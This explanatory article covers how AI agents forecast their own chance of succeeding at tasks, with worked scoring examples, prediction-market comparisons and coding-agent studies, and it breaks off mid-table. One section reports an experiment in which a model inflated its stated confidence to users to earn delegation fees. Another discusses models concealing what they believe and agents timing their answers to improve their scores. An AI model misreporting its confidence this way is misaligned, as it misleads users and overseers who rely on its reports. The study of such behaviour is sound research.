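# When to Ask an AI Agent How Likely It Is to Succeed at Its Task

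## What a success forecast is and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands, searching the web or making moves in a game. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one. A success forecast is the agent's own stated probability that its current attempt will succeed. An evaluator can ask for a forecast before the agent starts, at any step while it works, or after it finishes but before anyone grades the result. A trustworthy forecast could help someone decide whether to give the agent a task at all, or how carefully to check the finished work.

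*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who needs an error in an authentication service fixed. Before any code is written, an agent that can read the repository but not run or change anything estimates a 72% chance of success. The estimate is 78% halfway through the work and 92% once the patch is complete, but the patch fails.

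In that set-up, a separate agent running on the same model as the coding agent answers the question each time. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) instead ask the working agent itself after every action.

Work with a true 92% chance of success still fails about one time in twelve, so one failure cannot show that 92% was the worst of the three answers. To judge the forecasts, we need to define precisely what they predict and then examine many of them.

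### The true chance at a step

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first step to the end. The history at step $t$, written $h_t$, is everything the agent has seen and done up to that point, including the task description. Let $Y = 1$ if the run succeeds and $Y = 0$ if it fails. A success forecast at step $t$ aims at the true chance at that step:

$$q_t = P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) interprets $q_t$, the true chance of success at step $t$, as the share of runs that would succeed if the same agent continued many times from the saved state at that step. If 60 of 100 continuations of a half-finished bug fix end in a working patch, $q_t$ is about 0.6, whatever number the agent states. The value depends on the agent, its tools and its limits. Barkan and colleagues, for instance, asked for the chance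 of success within a budget of 70 tool calls, and a smaller budget could have made the true chance lower.

The true chance of success can rise or fall during a run. Suppose it is 0.6 and the agent then runs some tests. Half the time the tests pass and the chance rises to 0.9, and half the time they fail and it drops to 0.3. The average is still 0.6, and in general the expected next value equals the current one. So over a whole set of runs, the average true chance is the same at every step, counting finished runs as 1 if they succeeded and 0 if they failed. That average equals the base rate, the share of all runs that succeed. If an agent's average forecast climbs from 72% to 92% over a large set of runs, at least one of those averages is wrong.

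Once the patch is final, the true chance of success is already 0 or 1, provided the hidden tests always give the same result on the same code. The agent may be unable to tell which, and its best forecast is then the success rate among finished patches that it can't tell apart from this one. The true chance moves towards 0 or 1 as a run goes on, so the scores depend on when the agent is asked.

A forecast of whether the whole run will succeed differs from confidence that the current step is right. A coding agent may open the wrong file, back out, and go on to write a working patch. It may also make a series of edits that each compile but together produce the wrong fix. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the run's outcome as the forecast target because long tasks have many valid routes. Several actions can be right at the same step, so "correct step" has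 no clear meaning, but a grader can check the outcome.

Multiplying the step confidences together does not give the run's chance of success either. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove this with a coin in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In their example, a task has two steps that must both succeed, and each succeeds half the time. A confidence of 50% at each step is exactly right, and the product is 25%. But if the same coin flip decides both steps, the run succeeds half the time when both need heads, and never when one needs heads and the other needs tails.

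### From "P(I know)" to "P(I succeed)"

The idea of asking a language model about its own chances of success predates agents. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, worked mostly with questions that a model answers in one go, and studied two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives, after proposing an answer, that the answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it gives, before proposing an answer, that it will answer the question correctly.

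Training and testing P(IK) required a true value for each question. The model answered each question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the share of correct answers served as the true value. Twenty correct answers out of 30 give a true value of two thirds. For a task with only one step, this is the true chance at that step.

P(IK) measures a model's chance of success, not its understanding. In an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks numbers at random. Another concern is that a model trained on P(IK) might learn how hard a question is for anyone, and nothing about itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so the forecasts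 reflected some self-knowledge, though the effect was small.

Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to agents with P(IS), "probability that I succeed". This is the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available when someone asks. That information may be the task description and the code, part of a run, or a finished patch. Fixing a bug takes a sequence of edits, commands and test runs, any of which can change the odds, whereas naming the capital of France takes only recall. Barkan and colleagues also distinguish confidence by when it is stated, using the terms "in-advance" and "after-the-fact". They note that most earlier research had studied after-the-fact confidence, and that studies of in-advance confidence had been limited to single-step tasks.

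### Ten forecasts, scored by hand

The ten bug fixes below are invented. An agent gives one forecast for each, and four of the ten succeed.

| Bug fix | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | success | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | success | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | success | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | failure | 0.81 |
| 5 | 70% | success | 0.09 |
| 6 | 70% | failure | 0.49 |
| 7 | 70% | failure | 0.49 |
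| 8 | 70% | failure | 0.49 |
| 9 | 50% | failure | 0.25 |
| 10 | 50% | failure | 0.25 |

Calibration is agreement between stated chances and success rates: forecasts of 70% should come true 70% of the time. Here the 90% forecasts came true in three cases out of four, the 70% forecasts in one out of four, and the 50% forecasts not at all. The gaps are 0.15, 0.45 and 0.50. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the forecasts:

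$$0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.34$$

Zero would be perfect, so this agent is badly overconfident.

Real forecasts rarely fall into such neat groups, so the evaluator has to sort them into bins. Lin and colleagues warn that the number of bins, and whether they have equal width or equal size, can change which method scores best. Small groups also give noisy results. Even if an agent's 50% forecasts are exactly right, two tasks with that forecast will both fail a quarter of the time, producing a gap of 0.50 like the one above.

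Discrimination is a separate property, the extent to which successful runs get higher forecasts than failed ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains AUROC as a bet. If you draw one success and one failure at random and bet that the success has the higher forecast, AUROC is how often you win. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 17, the two are tied in six, and the failure has the higher forecast in one. Counting each tie as half a win gives 20/24, or 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

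So the same ten forecasts are poorly calibrated but discriminate well. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it would still be 0.83 if the agent had stated 9%, 7% and 5% instead of 90%, 70% and 50%.

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. The last column adds up to 2.90, so the score is 0.29. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper because, when the true chance is $q$, a forecast of $c$ has an expected score of $q(1-q) + (c-q)^2$, which is lowest only when $c = q$.

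A score of 0.29 is worse than the 0.25 the agent would have got by answering 50% every time, whatever happened, even though it ranked its runs well. Kadavath and colleagues saw a score worse than 0.25 in practice. They trained a model's P(IK) on trivia alone and then tested it on story completion, where it gave low chances almost everywhere and had a Brier score of 0.431. Training on several kinds of task, including story completion, lowered the score to 0.108.

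A better baseline is a forecaster that always states the base rate, which is 40% for the ten bug fixes. All its forecasts fall into one group, which succeeds 40% of the time, so the ECE is zero. A forecaster that had to estimate the base rate from earlier tasks would have an ECE near zero. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.24, better than the agent's 0.29. The constant forecast beats the agent on two of the three measures, but it is useless for deciding which patches to check.

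Replacing the agent's 90% forecasts with 75%, its 70% forecasts with 25%, and its 50% forecasts with 0% corrects its numbers while keeping its ranking. ECE falls to zero, AUROC stays at 0.83, and the Brier score drops to 0.15. This overstates the improvement, because the new numbers are fitted to the same outcomes used to score them; a fair test would fit them on other runs. But it does show that the fault is in the agent's numbers rather than its ranking. Lin and colleagues describe Murphy's 1973 method of splitting the Brier score, which measures this fault. The agent's 0.29 consists of 0.24 from the base rate, plus 0.14 for poor calibration, minus 0.09 for separating likely successes from likely failures. The constant forecaster's score consists only of the 0.24 from the base rate.

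Some forecasts in experiments behave like a constant forecast of the base rate. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compares ways of estimating, from the full record of a run, whether a coding agent succeeded. One method used the probabilities the model had assigned to its own output, rescaled to match success rates. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python tasks, this method had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of only 0.520. Its Brier score was 0.230, almost the same as the 0.229 from forecasting the base rate of 35.6% every time. Another method, based on the model's internal activations, had a worse ECE of 0.040 but a better AUROC of 0.784 and Brier score of 0.179. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favor the first method, even though its forecasts contained almost no information about which runs succeeded.

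### What a good record can mean

None of these scores measures honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model's statement, its belief and the truth. A model is honest when its statement matches its belief, and accurate when its belief matches the truth. The paper counts an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie.

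An agent that sincerely gives every bug fix a 90% chance of success but completes 40% of them is honest and badly calibrated. If another agent can tell fairly well which of its runs will fail but states the base rate every time, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet it withholds what a user would want to know about which runs are likely to fail.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" as an umbrella term covering calibration and self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for a match between a model's expressed and internal confidence, which is closer to Ren's sense of honesty than to the table's sense of calibration.

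In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) separated dishonesty from ignorance by telling a model its true chance of success. The model then reported high or low confidence to a user, who decided whether to delegate the task. The model earned a fee for every delegated task, whether or not the work succeeded. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where the chance it had been given was below 50%.

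Whether this kind of inflation does lasting damage depends on whether the user can correct for it. If an agent always added ten points to its belief, its forecasts would stay in the same order, and a user who knew the habit could subtract the ten points. In this game the only possible reports were "high" and "low", so an inflated "high" was identical to a true one. Arghal and colleagues calculate that misreporting destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation, and that 71% of that loss came from information that even a fully sophisticated user could not recover.

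Outside such a game, the evaluator doesn't know what the agent believes, and so can compute calibration and discrimination from forecasts and outcomes but can't measure honesty. Sarfati and colleagues looked for this missing information inside a model that forecasts news events. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe and the model's stated confidence ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. This gap is only weak evidence that the model concealed what it believed, because the probe was trained on known outcomes and its better calibration may come from that training.

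In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that a model has a usable estimate of its own accuracy but fails to put it into words. In open models, they found one direction in the activations that tracks accuracy and another, almost perpendicular to it, that tracks stated confidence.

A stated number may also reflect how willing a model is to stand by its answer, rather than how likely it thinks it is to succeed. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Ratings on a ten-level scale predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. Confidence computed from the models' token probabilities showed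 almost no such gap. The experiments used questions and answers, not long runs, so it is unclear how far the results apply to an agent halfway through a bug fix. If they do apply, a forecast of 90% could be better evidence that the agent will stand by its patch than that the patch works.

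## Why scores improve as the outcome settles

An agent usually earns a better Brier score late in a run than at the start, even when its first forecast was as good as possible. As the run goes on, its history holds more evidence about how it will end, so a good forecast moves closer to 0 or 1. A forecaster that always states the true chance $q_t$ shows the effect of timing alone, because better judgment can't explain any change in its score.

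The truthful forecaster's forecast $c$ equals $q$, so only the first part of the expected Brier score, $q(1-q) + (c-q)^2$, remains. At step $t$ its expected score is the average over all runs:

$$B_t = E[q_t(1-q_t)]$$

The quantity inside the brackets is 0.25 when the true chance is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% or 10%, and about 0.01 when it is 99% or 1%.

This average can fall or stay level as information arrives, but it can't rise. In the earlier example, tests move a true chance of 0.6 to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. Before the tests, the truthful forecaster's expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Afterwards it is 0.09 in one case and 0.21 in the other, an average of 0.15. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of the new true chance, which lies 0.3 above or below the old one. The same holds at every step:

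$$E[q_{t+1}(1-q_{t+1}) \mid h_t] = q_t(1-q_t) - \mathrm{Var}(q_{t+1} \mid h_t)$$

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only when the next step reveals nothing about the outcome.

In a single run, the expected score can still go up. If an agent discovers a serious problem, its true chance of success may drop from 90% to 50%, which raises $q(1-q)$ from 0.09 to 0.25. The guarantee applies to the average over all runs, including those that have already failed. It also requires that the forecaster forget nothing, and an agent may lose the early part of a long history.

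The equation also implies that each expected fall in the score equals the expected squared change in the truthful forecast. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, citing a 2021 result by Augenblick, uses this to test Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts of public events. Over the second half of each question's life, the squared changes in the community's forecast added up to 0.024 on average, while its uncertainty fell by 0.019. The test could not reject the hypothesis that the community was updating correctly. Squared changes that added up to much more than the fall in uncertainty would have been a sign of overreaction to news.

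### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score shows which part of the score improves. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI agents that forecast real events, write it out for forecasts sorted into groups. Group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, an average forecast of $\bar p_k$ and a success rate of $\bar o_k$, and the base rate is $\bar o$:

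$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

The split is exact when all forecasts in a group are equal. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no forecaster can change it. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and its success rate. Resolution is high when the groups have very different success rates.

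If the same runs are scored at every step, the uncertainty term never changes. The truthful forecaster's calibration error is always zero, so all of its improvement comes from resolution, which for this forecaster is the variance of $q_t$ across runs.

An evaluator who reports only ECE would miss the improvement. Raghu and colleagues prove that a truthful forecaster gets a perfect ECE of zero, and so does one that replaces each truthful forecast with the average of its bin. The second forecaster gets this score even though averaging removes the information that distinguished runs within a bin.

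### A task with four stages

Suppose a task has four stages, an agent passes each with probability 0.8, and one failure ends the run. The true chance of success at the start is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. It rises with each stage the agent passes and drops to 0 at the first failure. The table includes every run at every stage, with a truthful forecast of 0 for those that have failed.

| Moment | Runs surviving | Truthful forecast for survivors | Expected Brier score | Resolution | AUROC |
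|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0.41 | 0.242 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After stage 1 | 80% | 0.51 | 0.200 | 0.042 | 0.67 |
| After stage 2 | 64% | 0.64 | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.80 |
| After stage 3 | 51% | 0.80 | 0.082 | 0.160 | 0.91 |
| After stage 4 | 41% | 1 | 0 | 0.242 | 1 |

After stage 2, for example, each surviving run has an expected score of 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230. Failed runs score 0, because the forecast and the outcome are both 0. Since 64% of runs survive, the average over all runs is 0.64 × 0.230 = 0.147.

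Calibration is perfect in every row, while the Brier score falls from 0.242 to 0 and AUROC rises from 0.5 (chance) to 1. Yet the forecaster never identifies which surviving runs will succeed, because at any given moment it gives them all the same probability. AUROC rises only because more runs have already failed, and the forecaster gives those runs a 0.

Suppose a second agent says 0.9 at the start of every run and gives truthful forecasts after that. Its first forecast has an expected score of 0.242 + (0.9 − 0.41)² = 0.482, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. But its average over the five moments is 0.182. An agent that makes a single, truthful forecast at the start scores 0.242. A table of the two results would rank the second agent above this one, even though the second agent's first forecast was more than double its real chance of success.

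The order reverses when both agents are scored at the same moments. Averaged over all five moments, an always-truthful agent scores 0.134 and the one that overstates scores 0.182. At the start alone, they score 0.242 and 0.482. Averaging therefore makes the overstatement look like a modest flaw. Pooling does the same to ECE, which for the second agent is 0.49 at the start but only about 0.10 across its forecasts from all five moments. A user deciding at the start whether to hand over the task would have had only that agent's forecast of 0.9 to go on.

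### How an evaluator can inflate a record

The simplest way to make an agent's forecasting record look better is to ask for forecasts late. If the only checkpoint comes after stage 3, both agents score 0.082, and the record leaves out that one of them forecasts a 0.9 chance of success at the start of every run. The score is a fair measure of forecasts made after stage 3, but it is misleading when used to decide whether to trust a forecast made before the work begins.

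Averaging in many late steps distorts the score in a similar way, even when the early forecasts stay in the data. The second agent's overstatement adds 0.24 to its score at the start, and the average divides that penalty by the number of checkpoints. If the evaluator asks five more times after stage 4, when every outcome is known, the second agent's average drops from 0.182 to 0.091 even though its earlier forecasts are unchanged. Long agent runs can have dozens of steps after the outcome is nearly settled, so correcting for step position matters most for them.

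An evaluator might instead let the agent revise its forecast and score only the last revision. Both agents then get a perfect 0 in the four-stage task, because the last revision comes after the final stage. This is why some forecasting contests have rules against late forecasts. In *Foresight Arena*, agents must submit by a deadline, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compare each forecast with the market price at that deadline. An agent that copies the market price gets an advantage of zero, no matter how much information the price already reflects.

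Missing forecasts are harder to spot. Suppose an agent gives a 0.9 probability of success whenever it is asked during a run, but the evaluator first asks after stage 1. By then, one in five runs has already failed without a forecast, and the evaluator drops those runs. The remaining runs succeed 51% of the time, so the agent appears to overstate its chances by 39 percentage points. Across all the runs it started, it overstates them by 49 points. Dropping the early failures also improves the agent's Brier score from 0.482 to 0.400.

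Dropping runs can make an agent's score better or worse, depending on which runs are dropped. The truthful forecaster scores 0.250 after stage 1 if only the surviving runs count, and a better 0.200 if the failed runs stay in with their correct forecasts of 0. An agent that chooses when to answer could improve its score by making sure the hard runs are the ones dropped.

Data on real forecasts have the same gaps. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* compares prices 30 days, 7 days and 24 hours before questions closed on Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on events. Of its 7,661 markets, only about 2,000 had enough price history for that comparison. Markets open for months may involve different kinds of questions from those open for a day, so early and late scores can differ because they come from different markets.

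### Accuracy near closing in prediction markets

Prediction markets and forecasting websites are good places to look for the same effect because they have long records of how probabilities changed over time. On an exchange such as Polymarket or Kalshi, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives the Metaculus community a Brier score of 0.126 on questions that had resolved by March 2023. A reader who looked up roughly the same questions on the site's track record page found a score of 0.092, about a quarter lower (lower is better). The scores differed because the page by default scored the forecast standing when each question resolved, while the higher figure came from the "all times" option, which averages over the whole period a question was open.

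That difference of 0.034 is large compared with the skill differences evaluators try to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to reliably detect an agent that beats the market by 0.02. If evaluators used a different setting for each of two forecasters, timing alone could easily produce a gap larger than 0.02.

News coverage can also emphasize accuracy measured close to the outcome. The 94% in the headline of Jakobson's *Polymarket is Up to 94% Accurate In Predicting Outcomes* is the accuracy of forecasts four hours before an event. Accuracy a month before was 90%.

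Isolating the effect of time requires following the same events throughout, as Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains* does. For 100 film awards, the Brier score fell from 0.164 at 39 days before the result to 0.130 in the final hour. For 1,019 professional basketball games, it fell only from 0.216 five days before the game to 0.199 an hour before. Earlier prizes in the awards season help predict later ones, but little happens in the days before a basketball game to settle who will win. So the score improves with time only as far as new information arrives. Likewise, an agent halfway through its step budget may have learned a lot or almost nothing about its chances.

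Brier scores don't always fall steadily as the outcome approaches. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) reports that the score for Polymarket markets with more than $1 million in trading rose from 0.0159 a day before they resolved to 0.0256 at 12 hours. The guarantee applies only to truthful forecasts over a fixed set of questions, so this rise could come from errors in the prices, a change in which markets had data, or chance.

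Both scores are much lower than the 0.165 that Servan-Schreiber (2026) reports in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* for 259 Polymarket markets, using the price halfway through each market's life. The two sets of markets differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to timing. Still, someone who wants to praise or criticize Polymarket can choose from a wide range of accurate scores.

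A market price from "a day before it resolved" can date from after the event. Hall and Paschal (2026) note in *Bellwether Political Prediction Markets Dataset* that Polymarket settles its markets 24 to 48 hours after the outcome is definitively known, while Kalshi typically takes 3 to 12 hours. A Polymarket price from 24 hours before settlement can therefore come from traders who already know the answer. For elections, Hall and Paschal avoid this by using the price at midnight, Coordinated Universal Time, as election day begins. Counting back from the moment of grading would be the equivalent mistake with a coding agent, because the patch may have been final for some time by then.

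When forecasts are compared can change which forecaster looks better. A New York Times analysis of the 2026 US midterm elections, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the race, prediction markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators. The markets did better only near Election Day, when the polls and forecasts had become stale.

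### Late forecasts can still be miscalibrated

Waiting gives a forecaster more information, but it doesn't correct a habit of overstating or understating the odds. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without waiting. *The knowability of the future* examines about one million resolved contracts and questions on four platforms and finds that calibration "emerges early", when information is scarce and uncertainty is high. The abstract of the published version, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, adds that closer analysis found systematic over- and underestimation in some important areas.

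Servan-Schreiber finds average calibration gaps of 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points on Kalshi, Polymarket and the play-money market Hypermind at the midpoint of each market's life. The Kalshi figure is less impressive than it looks because 88% of its contracts were priced between 45% and 50% at that point and 45.8% of those came true, so most of its prices were close to a constant forecast of the base rate.

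For the markets on US economic data in Laidlaw Scholars Network's analysis, the Brier score improved from 0.087 seven days before release to 0.080 one hour before, while ECE went from 0.023 to 0.024. The late prices were slightly more informative but no better calibrated.

Calibration can also get worse as the end approaches. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted a curve relating prices to outcomes, using trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Its slope is 1 when prices are neither too extreme nor too cautious, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are too cautious. For weather contracts on Kalshi, the slope was 0.97 one to two days before closing and 0.69 in the last hour. At the lower slope, leaving aside any general tilt towards "yes" or "no", a 90-cent contract would pay out about 82% of the time. Political contracts were priced too cautiously in the last hour,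 with a slope of 1.34, so a 70-cent contract would pay out about 76% of the time.

Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so these results describe contracts whose outcome still seemed open. Scores that include nearly settled contracts can look excellent in the last hour even if the prices of the open ones are unreliable. An agent's late forecasts could also score well because most of them are easy, even if the harder ones are unreliable.

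One way to check whether scores are improving because the outcome is settling is to compare the actual Brier score with the score a forecaster would expect if its probabilities were right. That expected score is the average of $c(1-c)$, where $c$ is the stated probability of success. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* plots both scores for Metaculus against the time left until each question resolved. In the four-stage task, the agent that says 0.9 at the start would expect a score of 0.09 but gets 0.482. If both scores fall together as the task proceeds, the outcome is becoming more certain and the forecaster is updating its probabilities to match.

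Asking later doesn't improve the score of a forecaster that doesn't notice the outcome settling. An agent that repeats 0.41 at every moment of the four-stage task scores 0.242 every time, though it stays perfectly calibrated. People can also miss decisive evidence. The worst community prediction discussed in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, judged by the forecast at resolution, was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default.

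An agent that misreads its progress can score worse the longer the evaluator waits to ask. Suppose it can't see its failures and assumes it has passed every stage. It gives success probabilities of 0.41, 0.51, 0.64, 0.80 and 1 in every run, just as a truthful agent does in a run that succeeds. Its expected Brier scores are 0.242, 0.252, 0.295, 0.394 and 0.590. By the end it is certain of success in every run, although 59% of them have failed. A coding agent that can't see the hidden tests risks the same mistake if it treats each finished edit as a stage passed.

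## Coding agents asked before, during and after the work

Two studies asked coding agents at several points how likely an attempt was to succeed, then checked the forecasts against tests the agents couldn't see. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent running on the same model. A truthful forecaster would get better at telling successes from failures as the work went on, but the agents didn't do so reliably in either study.

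### Hidden reasoning and forecasts made "before"

The simplest of Barkan's three experiments uses BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. In each task, a model writes one function and tests check it. The model first reads the task and replies with only a percentage. It is told not to solve the problem yet, and that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". The model writes the function in a separate conversation.

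Barkan and colleagues tested models from three families: Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC, which measures how well a model's predictions separate the tasks it solves from those it fails, seemed to improve too. Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Despite this drop in overconfidence, most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

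Some of these models can reason before they give a visible answer, and when a task calls for a single function, the whole solution fits inside that hidden reasoning. A model could draft the function and check it against the example in the task description before replying "90%". The evaluator would record this as a forecast made before the work, although the model had already attempted the task. In Kadavath's terms, the number would be closer to P(True) than to P(IK).

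Drafting a solution in hidden reasoning before forecasting can improve a model's scores without making it any better at predicting its results before it starts work. Suppose a model solves half of a set of tasks and can't tell from the descriptions which half. Its best advance forecast is 50% every time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25. Now suppose it drafts each solution in hidden reasoning before it forecasts, and submits that draft later. If half the drafts look good and 80% of those are right, while 20% of the others are right, the model can truthfully forecast 80% for the drafts that look good and 20% for the rest. Its AUROC rises to 0.80 and its Brier score falls to 0.16.

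Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero for all models that had one. They call this a significant limitation because those models would normally use reasoning. The results show how well a model can judge a task without reasoning, and a model that could think about the difficulty without solving the task might do better.

Longer tasks reduce the problem. An agent fixing a bug in a large repository has to open files and run commands before it knows what to change, so it can't solve the task in its initial reasoning. Barkan and colleagues allowed reasoning in their experiment on such tasks. Some of the leak probably remains, though. In Kaddour's "before" condition, the forecaster can read the entire repository and could work out a fix, but it can't run the fix, so it never sees a test result.

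### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In Barkan's second experiment, the model still forecasts before each task but can learn from earlier ones. It receives nine contract offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. A correct function earns $1 and a wrong one costs $1. For each contract, the model estimates its chance of success and accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the code and sees the result. All of this stays in the conversation for the next offer.

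The experiment drew its tasks from a pool of 271 that every model in the original line-up had solved and a pool of 193 that every one had failed. Each sequence had nine tasks, and the experiment used each of the 512 possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable tasks once. Half the contracts were therefore solvable, and a model would break even by accepting all of them or by declining all of them.

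If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable contracts and a share $b$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract in dollars is:

$$\frac{a-b}{2}$$

A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents. A model that accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 92% of the unsolvable ones earns 3 cents. If it instead accepted 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it would earn 15 cents without being any better at ranking tasks.

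Claude Sonnet 3.5 increased its profits mostly by declining more contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, but its AUROC hadn't risen. GPT-4.1 ranked tasks slightly better with experience, but it still accepted almost as many contracts as before and made a profit close to zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn considerably more, mostly by declining more often. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even though half the contracts were unsolvable.

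The instructions may have helped, since they describe accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence and tell the model to be "more judicious" afterwards. But the same instructions applied to all nine contracts, so they can't by themselves explain a change between the first and the ninth, and the failures must have mattered too.

Each model accepted nearly all contracts for which its forecast was above some threshold and declined nearly all the others. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. The evidence is weakened by the fact that the model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so it could have chosen the decision to match the forecast.

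A forecast made before the work starts can draw on the known results of other tasks, so getting more evidence doesn't require asking later in the run. In this experiment, that evidence improved the models' decisions more than their ability to tell which tasks they would complete.

### Asking after every tool call

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues followed agents through long tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software. An agent edits the repository, and tests then check whether the problem is fixed. The researchers ran 499 of the tasks with five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a piece of Python, and rarely needed them all. After every call, the researchers told the agent how many calls it had used and asked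 how likely it was to fix the problem with the rest. Once the agent had submitted its work, they asked how likely it was that the edits had fixed the problem.

The instructions told the agents that the test was of their forecasts and not of their success. Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the agents became familiar with each task. For most models they didn't:

- All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, on average, as they worked.
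- Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident.
- Discrimination after submission was significantly better than at step 1 for four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning.
- The models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others, and some did worse.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the early steps and later fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, which at first separated successes from failures. For example, forecasts for both groups might start near 70%. After a few steps, they might be 90% for future successes and 75% for future failures. By the end, the forecasts for failures might have risen to 88%, closing most of the gap.

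"Step 1" comes after the first tool call, so the experiment has no forecast from before the work began. When an agent submitted early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last forecast forward to step 70. This keeps every run in the average, so the rising confidence can't be a result of failed runs dropping out. But the AUROC at step 60 therefore mixes new forecasts with ones that agents made at step 20 before submitting.

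Several Sonnet models improved their AUROC significantly when they reflected on the submitted work. The code had not changed since their last forecast during the run, but the question had changed from whether the agent would fix the problem to whether its edits were right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wording of the question rather than the timing.

### A separate agent reads the work

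Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark where the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro on 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 27%. The separate forecaster could read and search files but couldn't run code.

Before the work, this forecaster had the task description and the repository. During the work, it had the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the run's steps. Afterwards, it had the finished patch and the changed repository. In another condition, also after the work, the forecaster was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

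| Model (success rate) | When asked | AUROC | Mean forecast | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 0.62 | 70% | 0.35 |
| | 25% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.32 |
| | 50% | 0.51 | 63% | 0.32 |
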